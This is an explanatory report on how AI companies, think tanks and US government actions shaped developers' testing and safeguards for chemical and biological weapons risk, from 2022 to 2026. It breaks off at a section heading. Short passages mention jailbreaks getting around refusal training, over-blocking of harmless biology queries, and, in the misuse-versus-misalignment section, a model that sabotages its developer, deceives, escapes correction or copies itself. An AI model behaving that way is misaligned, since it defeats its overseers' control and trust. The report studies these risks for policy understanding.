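# How government security concerns shaped AI developers' focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

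## What is the CBRN focus, and what did developers worry about before it?

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which security policy groups together because each can cause mass casualties. Since 2023, the leading AI developers have tested whether new models could help someone make such a weapon, and have added safeguards to those that might. These measures apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best ones available at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Biological design tools, which learn from protein or gene sequences instead of mainly from text, raise a related worry, but the companies developed their safeguards around chatbots.

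AI developers' CBRN work focuses mostly on biology, with some attention to chemistry. Several companies have dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from their policies or never included them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists biology and chemistry as one category for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and biology alone for G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, now has two weapons thresholds, both covering only chemical and biological weapons.

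Three government documents appeared in 2023 as the CBRN focus took hold: the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in July, a US executive order in October, and the declaration of the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November. It is unclear whether these documents caused the focus, because OpenAI had recruited experts on chemical, biological and nuclear risks to test its GPT-4 model before any of them existed.

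### How developers test and guard against weapons help

The work usually starts before release with red teaming, in which people or programs try to get a model to behave dangerously so that the developer can fix it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes more than 50 outside experts, in fields including nuclear risk, law and education, who tested early versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the choice of testers affects the findings. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the recruiting probably favored the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

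Red teaming can show that a model will give a dangerous answer, but not that the answer helps anyone, since the same information may be in a library. Developers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other tools, such as a search engine. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial that gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Groups that small leave a lot of room for chance, and the trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* counts access to laboratories and sensitive materials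 as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

Uplift also depends on the point of comparison, which differs between companies. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023. The same model could therefore show much more uplift on one company's measure than on another's.

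A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. It sets capability thresholds, levels at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Its higher threshold is the ability to replace the few specialists on whom novel weapons of this kind now depend. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared name biological, chemical or CBRN weapons as a threat. The exception, from the Canadian company Cohere, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

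The simplest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Users find ways around it, known as jailbreaks, so developers add classifiers, which are separate models that scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's classifiers target jailbreaks that reliably extract long chains of weapons-related help, and don't try to block every fact a textbook would supply. The same protections include more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without safeguards.

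Blocking queries hinders legitimate users, especially biologists. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a less capable model answered queries on some sensitive topics. This affected under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% because too many had caught harmless work, though virology and toxicology remained blocked.

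As a last resort, developers can hold a model back. Nine of the twelve frameworks state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level is not released until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, with an internal group of OpenAI leaders advising on the safeguards. Companies set these rules for themselves and can loosen them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy promised a pause if safeguards fell behind. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to some measures regardless of what its rivals do. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but declines to commit to those alone.

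In two cases from 2025, the framework led developers to release models with extra safeguards. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its stronger safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging in its publication *ChatGPT agent* that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. By September 2026, Anthropic had reached a firmer conclusion. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

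### Misuse and misalignment

All these measures guard against misuse, meaning harm caused by people who use a model for bad purposes. Misalignment is a different problem, in which a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend and can cause harm even if nobody wants it to. Governments more often refer to loss of control, the outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

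The remedies also differ, since a classifier that blocks answers about weapons does nothing about a model that quietly sabotages the company using it. Anthropic's current policy relies instead on limits to what the model can reach inside the company, on monitoring, and on evidence about whether the model tends to deceive. The boundary blurs in places, because a model that goes along too readily with a malicious request has also departed from its developer's intentions. Anthropic's alignment tests count such cooperation as a failing.

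Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison name weapons. Only three (those of Google DeepMind, the Korean company Naver, and Elon Musk's xAI) list misalignment or loss of control by name, though others cover related dangers such as AI that automates AI research. The risks a framework lists are a poor measure of how much effort a developer puts into each, but such gaps still prompt the charge of crowding out, in which one priority takes money, staff, attention or authority that another would otherwise have had.

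### What developers tested for from 2020 to 2022

In the years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, published safety testing dealt mostly with what a model might say to or about ordinary people. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) lists the harms that researchers had documented by then: social bias, toxic language, leaks of personal information from training data, help with disinformation, extremist text and false statements.

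An Anthropic study is a good example of the period. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make an AI assistant behave badly in open conversation, and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the researchers used those choices to train a model that scores harmlessness. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Among models trained on human preferences, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no such trend.

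Reviewers then sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence and incitement, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Terrorism was among the rarer ones. In the full collection, a separate cluster of 916 attacks sought personal information. The ranking reflects what the workers thought to try, and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks, so it is weak evidence about which dangers were largest.

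Some crowdworkers did ask how to make a bomb. Ganguli and colleagues admitted that they did not know how to judge the answers without weapons expertise, which the crowdworkers may not have had. They suggested having specialist organizations do such testing. The later focus on CBRN thus changed the testers as well as the subject, because, unlike recognizing an insult, judging whether an answer about a pathogen is right takes a specialist.

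Developers kept testing for the older harms. Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and elections. But the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers only catastrophic risks, sets no thresholds for them.

### How much force a government document has

The companies that made voluntary commitments at the White House face no legal penalty for breaking them. Their reasons to comply are their reputations and the prospect of stricter rules. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it reaches private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted or through government spending. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", its term for broad, large models that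 could seriously endanger security or public health. The next president can cancel such an order by signing another, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

A summit declaration records a view that governments share. It does not legally bind them, and companies are not parties to it. A law binds everyone within its scope, usually carries penalties, and lasts until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.

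DNA order screening illustrates the difference. Sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is. The US health department issued guidance on this in 2010 and updated it in 2023, but sellers were free to ignore it, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Biden's order went further by requiring researchers to buy from sellers that screen as a condition of federal funding. That would cover most biological research but not a lone attacker without a grant. CSET concluded that Congress would have to pass a law to cover everyone.

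Some instruments mix these types. Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so the law enforces promises that the companies largely write themselves.

### Originating, spreading and fixing a priority

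The claim that governments drove the CBRN focus can mean three things, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

A government originates a priority when companies would not have adopted it without official prompting. Dates are the first evidence to check, but they can mislead because companies often act before a rule they expect. For example, OpenAI prepared a progress report on its July promises for the Bletchley summit. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the report as *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* and dates it to 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. A government can also originate a priority without originating the worry behind it. OpenAI listed weapons as one of twelve risks for GPT-4, and a government that raised them above the other eleven would have done this.

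To judge whether a government spread a priority, we can take companies that lacked it and compare what they did before and after the government applied pressure. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later, and METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Some of the twelve might have appeared anyway, because companies wanted to imitate Anthropic and OpenAI or reassure customers, and the count doesn't show which.

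A government fixes a priority in place when it makes the practice hard to abandon, no matter who had the idea. This shows only when commercial interest or a new administration favors dropping it. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators thus gave legal force to content that came from companies. By May 2026, OpenAI (2026) was publishing a separate document to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules, with its own framework still as the foundation.

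### Main events, August 2022 to November 2026

- August 2022: OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and begins recruiting outside experts to test it.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 and lists weapons proliferation among the risks it explored.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework.
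- October 2023: President Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park and issue a joint declaration.
- December 2023: OpenAI issues its first framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to the 18th.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the executive order.
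- May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under its stronger weapons safeguards.
- July 2025: The EU publishes its Code of Practice, and OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry.
- September 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 53.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy and separates company plans from industry-wide recommendations.
- June 2026: Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group.
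- July 2026: Both models are back after US export controls, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports.
- August 2026: Anthropic cuts Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%.
- September 2026: Anthropic judges that its newest model could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon.
- November 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 with biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical researchers to apply for Mythos.

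## Who raised the alarm about biological weapons first, companies or governments?

Governments had worried about biological weapons for decades before chatbots existed. In Washington, the newer warning that a chatbot might help someone make such a weapon came mostly from AI companies, the specialists they hired and a few well-funded think tanks, and officials took it up within months. The earliest well-known demonstration of the danger is a partial exception, because a government laboratory prompted it.

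### A question from a Swiss laboratory

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference series called Convergence. According to Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, the laboratory invited researchers to one of these meetings to consider security risks in chemistry, biology and related technologies. It also invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to search for new drugs. The organizers wanted a talk on how someone might misuse such tools, so the company's researchers used their own molecule generator to design toxic compounds. It produced deadly designs in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Suuberg (2022), in *Six Hours, 40,000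 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, gives the number of candidates as 40,000.

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals published the result in March 2022 with one co-author from King's College London and one from Spiez Laboratory. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies.

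Urbina and colleagues had a list of computer-generated designs for chemicals. They hadn't worked with living organisms or a public chatbot. It is also hard to credit either side with the idea, because a government body raised the question and a company answered it together with one of that body's experts.

### OpenAI's tests before the release of GPT-4

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. It said it chose their fields based partly on risks that researchers had already observed in language models and on users' growing interest in certain subjects. That explanation suggests the company was following its own judgment more than a government request, although OpenAI noted that it had other reasons too.

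Testers spent 10 to 40 hours each on the model, and most of those Murgia (2023) interviewed for *OpenAI's red team* earned about $100 an hour. They included a Nairobi lawyer, a community college English instructor and a student of online hate speech, so weapons were one of many concerns.

The weapons testers put questions about all four CBRN categories to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI still concluded that access to the model was not enough to build a weapon, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment. Many of GPT-4's answers were also vague, impractical or wrong. The finding about speed is tentative because, according to Gaulkin (2023) in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI*, nobody rigorously compared GPT-4 with other methods.

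The testers had different impressions. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that after he connected GPT-4 to outside sources of information, it proposed a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. OpenAI reported that its testers could not get the model to design new substances, so White's result may have depended on the added tools. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours testing, mostly on a version without the safety training. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin.

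Kahn's remark is weaker evidence about biology than it first appears, because she mainly examined disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data. In an interview that Murgia published two weeks later, Kahn was more impressed, saying she had not expected such detailed instructions when she asked about a cyberattack on military systems.

OpenAI did borrow its definition of weapons proliferation from NATO, which Gaulkin suspected was a first for a Silicon Valley product launch. John Burden, who studies the evaluation of AI systems at Cambridge, told Gaulkin that policy papers had discussed these dangers as a future threat, but that he had not previously seen a developer describe the results of testing a real system for them.

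### Anthropic hires a former weapons inspector

Anthropic started about six months after OpenAI and went much further into biology. It turned to Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector who led the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Casagrande told a Senate forum in December 2023 that his firm had worked with AI developers since February, and that Anthropic had made the first approach (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*).

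Casagrande's team, which included virologists and microbiologists, wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a language model's answers can vary. The models made many mistakes and sometimes invented answers, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

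To examine the trend, the team asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions of the model that simulated its performance several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that he would probably have judged the risk low if he had done the study in 2022, and that a study in 2024 might find models that could truly help an attacker.

This is a better design than a handful of alarming conversations because it samples many answers and compares generations of models. But it measures what a model knows rather than uplift, as Casagrande told the senators. He said that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison with ordinary tools, and that a small experiment by the think tank RAND, with Gryphon's help, had given mixed results. He also had a commercial interest, since developers were paying his firm to study the subject.

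Anthropic published its own summary, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, on 26 July 2023. The company reported spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who used a version of Claude without the public product's monitoring. Anthropic thought that the help a model could give was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and expected real danger in two to three years. When it published the summary, it had already changed its training to reduce harmful answers about biology and added classifiers to its public model. The White House had announced the voluntary commitments only five days earlier, so Anthropic can hardly have built these safeguards in response.

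In a second, broader project for Anthropic, Gryphon brought together more than 20 biosecurity experts to list other ways of misusing biology, such as damaging ecosystems or industries that depend on biology. Casagrande said he wanted to stop developers from taking too narrow a view of safety.

### The White House briefing of April 2023

Casagrande took his findings to the White House three months before Anthropic published any of them. Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024) dates his visit to April 2023, and a longer Bloomberg article places it in the spring of that year. The briefing therefore came about two months after Gryphon began its work and a month after OpenAI released GPT-4.

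Casagrande brought a small black box to a briefing in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes with ingredients that a chatbot had helped choose. The tubes contained synthetic DNA, which is not infectious without laboratory work. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who would soon run a classroom exercise on chatbots and pandemics, had helped Casagrande buy the DNA. Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government as he saw fit. The account comes from the Bloomberg reporter Riley Griffin's interviews with officials who attended.

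Some chemists were unimpressed. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a blog post that quotes the article at length, compared the tubes to a raw steak and argued that university libraries would help an attacker more than a chatbot would. Casagrande himself called the box a stunt. If the box impressed the officials more than the data did, the episode is good evidence that the demonstration influenced them but does little to establish the danger.

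Griffin said on Bloomberg's podcast that the early briefings began a "massive undertaking by government" to rethink biological risk. That may be true of AI, but the evidence is the recollections of people in the room and the fact that the executive order came six months later. Others were making the same case to the White House and Congress at the time.

### Senate testimony and the biosecurity bills

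Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, had given a similar warning in Senate testimony on 8 March 2023, a month before Casagrande's briefing.

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought up biology only when a senator pressed him. The opening remarks dealt with personal data, disinformation and inequality (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), but they are poor evidence of what senators cared about because an AI imitation of the chair, Richard Blumenthal, wrote and delivered them. Senator Jon Ossoff later asked Altman which capabilities worried him enough to regulate. According to The Washington Times (2023), Altman was reluctant to answer. He first mentioned models that can manipulate people's beliefs, then added that help with creating "novel biological agents" would be "a great threshold". When a reporter asked him after the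 hearing for an example of scary AI, he named the design of new pathogens first and hacking second (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a much more developed case when he testified on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), he sorted the dangers of AI by when they would arrive. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already present, and systems that escape human control were further off. He asked the senators to focus most on the next two to three years, when models might help people cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. He offered private briefings to any senator who wanted the details.

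Amodei also proposed that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, with top priority for national security risks such as the misuse of biology, computer systems or radiological materials. He said the tests "could also cover" bias, misinformation, privacy and child safety. Amodei's company was thus asking Congress to rank weapons above the kinds of harm its own published tests had focused on a year earlier.

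Senators of both parties were alarmed, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). Amodei told them that every official Anthropic had recently briefed found its results unsettling. This is the company's own account of how officials reacted, but those Bloomberg interviewed remembered the April briefing similarly.

The day after the hearing, Anthropic wrote that it had been pleased to "advocate for and join" the White House commitments, which included testing for biological and cyber risks. This is the plainest statement from 2023 that a company had influenced the government, rather than the reverse. But Anthropic didn't explain what it had asked for or whether officials already wanted the same thing, and companies have reason to claim a role in shaping the rules they follow.

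Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced two Senate bills on AI and biological weapons on 18 July, before the hearing and the commitments. The first would have directed the health department to assess how AI could help people develop new pathogens. It also had House sponsors from both parties, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). The second called for a public health strategy against the misuse of AI, particularly for biological or chemical weapons, according to *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, from Senator Budd's office.

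Amodei's testimony cannot have caused these bills, but the senators were responding to other people's alarm. *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), from Senator Markey's office, explains that the bills followed "increasing warnings" about AI and weapons. The two senators sat on the health committee, which was renewing the country's main law on pandemic preparedness. According to the office's *HELP Committee Advances Senator Markey's Provisions to Guard Against Health Risks*, the committee drew on the first bill when it added a National Academies report on the health risks of AI. So Congress already had a committee and a statute that could cover a new biological worry, which other harms from AI often lacked.

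### Think tanks and the people who paid them

Groups outside the companies also briefed Washington. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation that gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid for much of the surrounding policy work. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing an AI catastrophe as a top priority. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing a Politico investigation, wrote that the foundation was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that most of the well-financed AI policy groups that had recently opened in the city had links to the same movement.

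Matheny's career shows how hard it can be to separate officials from outsiders. He was the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown research center, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, then went to RAND. He was one of the five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic when the company announced it in September 2023. Moskovitz had also been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

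Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to write the executive order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican critic of the order, repeated the main findings in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which covers the safety and security of AI models. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress that September. This overlap is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than Cruz suggested, because RAND was already advising the White House and its official may have been recommending provisions that he knew were coming.

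Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Senator Ted Cruz put the figure at $16 million. The funding continued after Biden's order was revoked. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2025) records another $2.5 million in May 2025, for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion.

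RAND played down its part in the order. Its spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that RAND's job is to do research and share its expertise with policymakers. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and later told Fox News that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order. Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before the president signed it, which is consistent with RAND's statement if its staff did the work without him.

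Ben Buchanan, a former official, has answered similar criticism. Matheny, while in the White House, hired Buchanan, a CSET colleague, under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no laws or ethics rules, and that his only bosses were the president and senior White House aides. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. It credits Buchanan mainly with restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which has little to do with biological weapons.

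These ties show access and probably a shared outlook, but not that a donor or an AI company dictated what the government wrote about biology. Cruz's letter is also weak evidence on that point, because most of it argues that the order was a means of censoring speech.

Biosecurity specialists disagreed with one another. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, supported the warning. In *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, he told senators that language models and biological design tools could, now or in the foreseeable future, help someone deliberately create a pandemic threat. In Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), however, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programs, argued that AI cannot replace hands-on laboratory skill. The reporter noticed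 that AI researchers who warned of biological weapons rarely mentioned such objections. If so, the warning about chatbots spread from AI companies and one part of the biosecurity profession, while another part remained unconvinced.

### What governments already had

The argument that governments led rests on much earlier events. Most of the world's countries had joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, and the US health department had advised DNA sellers to screen their orders since 2010. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein also tried to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet, and Congress passed a narrow ban later that decade, as Semafor recounts. With this history, officials needed little persuading that a machine that answers technical questions could be a security problem.

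A few early warnings about AI itself came from people close to government. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, called AI-powered biological warfare the "biggest issue" in a September 2022 press interview, which a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center cites. But OpenAI had begun recruiting its testers a month earlier, and Schmidt was at least as much a technology executive as a former official.

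Serving officials made their best-known statements after the companies' briefings. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, talked about chatbots and weapons in an August 2023 interview with Fortune (*White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, 2023). She called the danger "big and obvious", then spent longer on biased data, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and privacy. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons" that November. In May 2024 Liz Sherwood-Randall, the president's homeland security adviser, gave a speech on bioterrorism and converging technologies, and spent much of it on the medical promise of combining AI with biology (*Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security*, 2024).

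### How well the dates separate the two accounts

OpenAI's case is the hardest to explain by government pressure. The company began recruiting testers in August 2022, three months before its release of ChatGPT made AI one of the most popular subjects in Congress, so it had little political attention to anticipate. However, OpenAI didn't date its weapons tests separately from its other tests, so some could have taken place as late as March 2023.

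Anthropic approached Gryphon in February 2023, when politicians were already watching chatbots closely. It could have picked biology partly because officials would take the subject seriously, and it later remarked that governments are naturally familiar with national security. In that case, government concerns would have influenced Anthropic's choice without any official making a request, but that would not make the government the source of the warning. By Casagrande's account, a company hired him, and he then briefed the White House.

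Companies were the first to test chatbots for help with weapons and the first to show officials the results. Governments contributed the category of CBRN weapons, decades of expertise and, from July 2023, the authority to ask every leading developer for the same tests. Company heads have kept raising the subject. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft jointly warned Congress about it, according to Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026).

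The main doubt concerns Matheny, who warned the Senate a month before Casagrande's briefing. He had left the White House only nine months before his warning. If he and his colleagues were already discussing AI and biological weapons there, part of the alarm began inside the government, and the administration had started to worry before Casagrande briefed it.

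## What did the July 2023 White House commitments ask for?

On 21 July 2023, President Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House to announce eight promises about how the companies would develop and release their AI models. These seven included most of the companies with the necessary expertise, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington security policy think tank.

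The White House had been talking to some of the companies since at least May, when Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies then requested another meeting, on cybersecurity threats, according to the White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration also consulted 20 other governments. Since Anthropic had advocated for the commitments, their content probably reflects what both officials and some companies wanted.

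### The eight commitments

The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), takes up about three pages. The companies promised to:

1. Red-team major new models, using both their own staff and outside experts.
2. Share information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders.
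4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognize AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fall short and how they affect fairness and bias.
7. Prioritize research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

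Weapons come up only in the commitment on red teaming, while bias and discrimination come up there and in the commitments on public reports and research.

### The risks that companies promised to test for

Companies agreed to look for misuse and harm to society when they red-teamed their models, and for national security concerns, of which the text gives "bio, cyber" as examples. They also agreed to give "significant attention" to five risks:

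- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a system that makes it easier to develop, acquire or use a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which can also help defenders
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including its capacity to control physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself, or "self-replicate"
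- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The list of risks in the commitments does not include nuclear weapons, although OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 on them. Of the listed risks, self-replication is the closest to loss of control, because people would struggle to shut down a model that could copy itself to other computers.

The list does not rank the risks, although biology comes first and the fact sheet gives biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of the most significant risks before it mentions "broader societal effects". A company that tested only for weapons or only for bias would have broken its promise. Four days later, by contrast, Amodei asked the Senate to put national security tests first.

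The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already red-teamed their models before release, and that the commitment has little detail on what the testing should look like or who should do it. Companies also promised to publish their safety evaluations, but only to the extent that publishing results on dangerous capabilities is responsible. That exception is reasonable for weapons, since a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker, but it also makes weapons tests some of the hardest for outsiders to check.

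### Which models the promises covered

The July text's model-specific promises apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. Existing models were therefore exempt, as were new ones that were no more powerful than the best existing models, so a company trailing OpenAI could keep releasing models without having promised to test them.

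Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, objected to this in letters to all seven chief executives. Warner (2023) argued that less capable models can be misused most often because more people use them. He asked the companies to extend every promise to those models, and to add new ones against sexual images made without consent, real-time facial recognition and help with producing biological or chemical agents. Warner also wrote that the July commitments contained much of what he had requested in April. He summarized the April letter as mainly about security and transparency, so it is weak evidence that the commitments covered weapons because of him.

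The eight companies that joined in September 2023 signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It covers any model more powerful than the company's current best, so even a small developer had to test its next flagship model. But the companies had to consider the five risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This qualifier makes sense for Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to help anyone make a chemical weapon, but it also lets each company decide whether weapons testing is relevant.

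### What the text left out

Neither version has rules for open release, in which a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and modify. Companies agreed to protect unreleased weights from theft, and the fact sheet adds that they should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company could consider the risks, publish the weights anyway, and still meet that condition. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a GovAI post, Ee and O'Brien found the omission unsurprising because the companies disagreed about open release. Meta had openly released some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant. The gap is serious for weapons risks because a developer's safeguards do not bind people who have the weights.

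Ee and O'Brien also noticed that the text has no explicit rule linking test results to release decisions. A company could find that a model gave real help with a weapon and still launch it without violating the commitment as written. Companies did not have to brief senior managers on the results, or let outside experts test the final version instead of an earlier one. Frontier safety frameworks, beginning with Anthropic's that September, were an attempt to supply such a rule.

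### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days later, on 26 July, four of the seven signatories (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to identify best practices and support independent evaluation of models. The companies had just promised to establish or join such a forum. Ee and O'Brien thought that White House support for sharing information might also ease fears that cooperation on safety would break antitrust law.

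Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the commitments but did not help to found the forum. Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024.

### Who signed, and who tested for weapons risk

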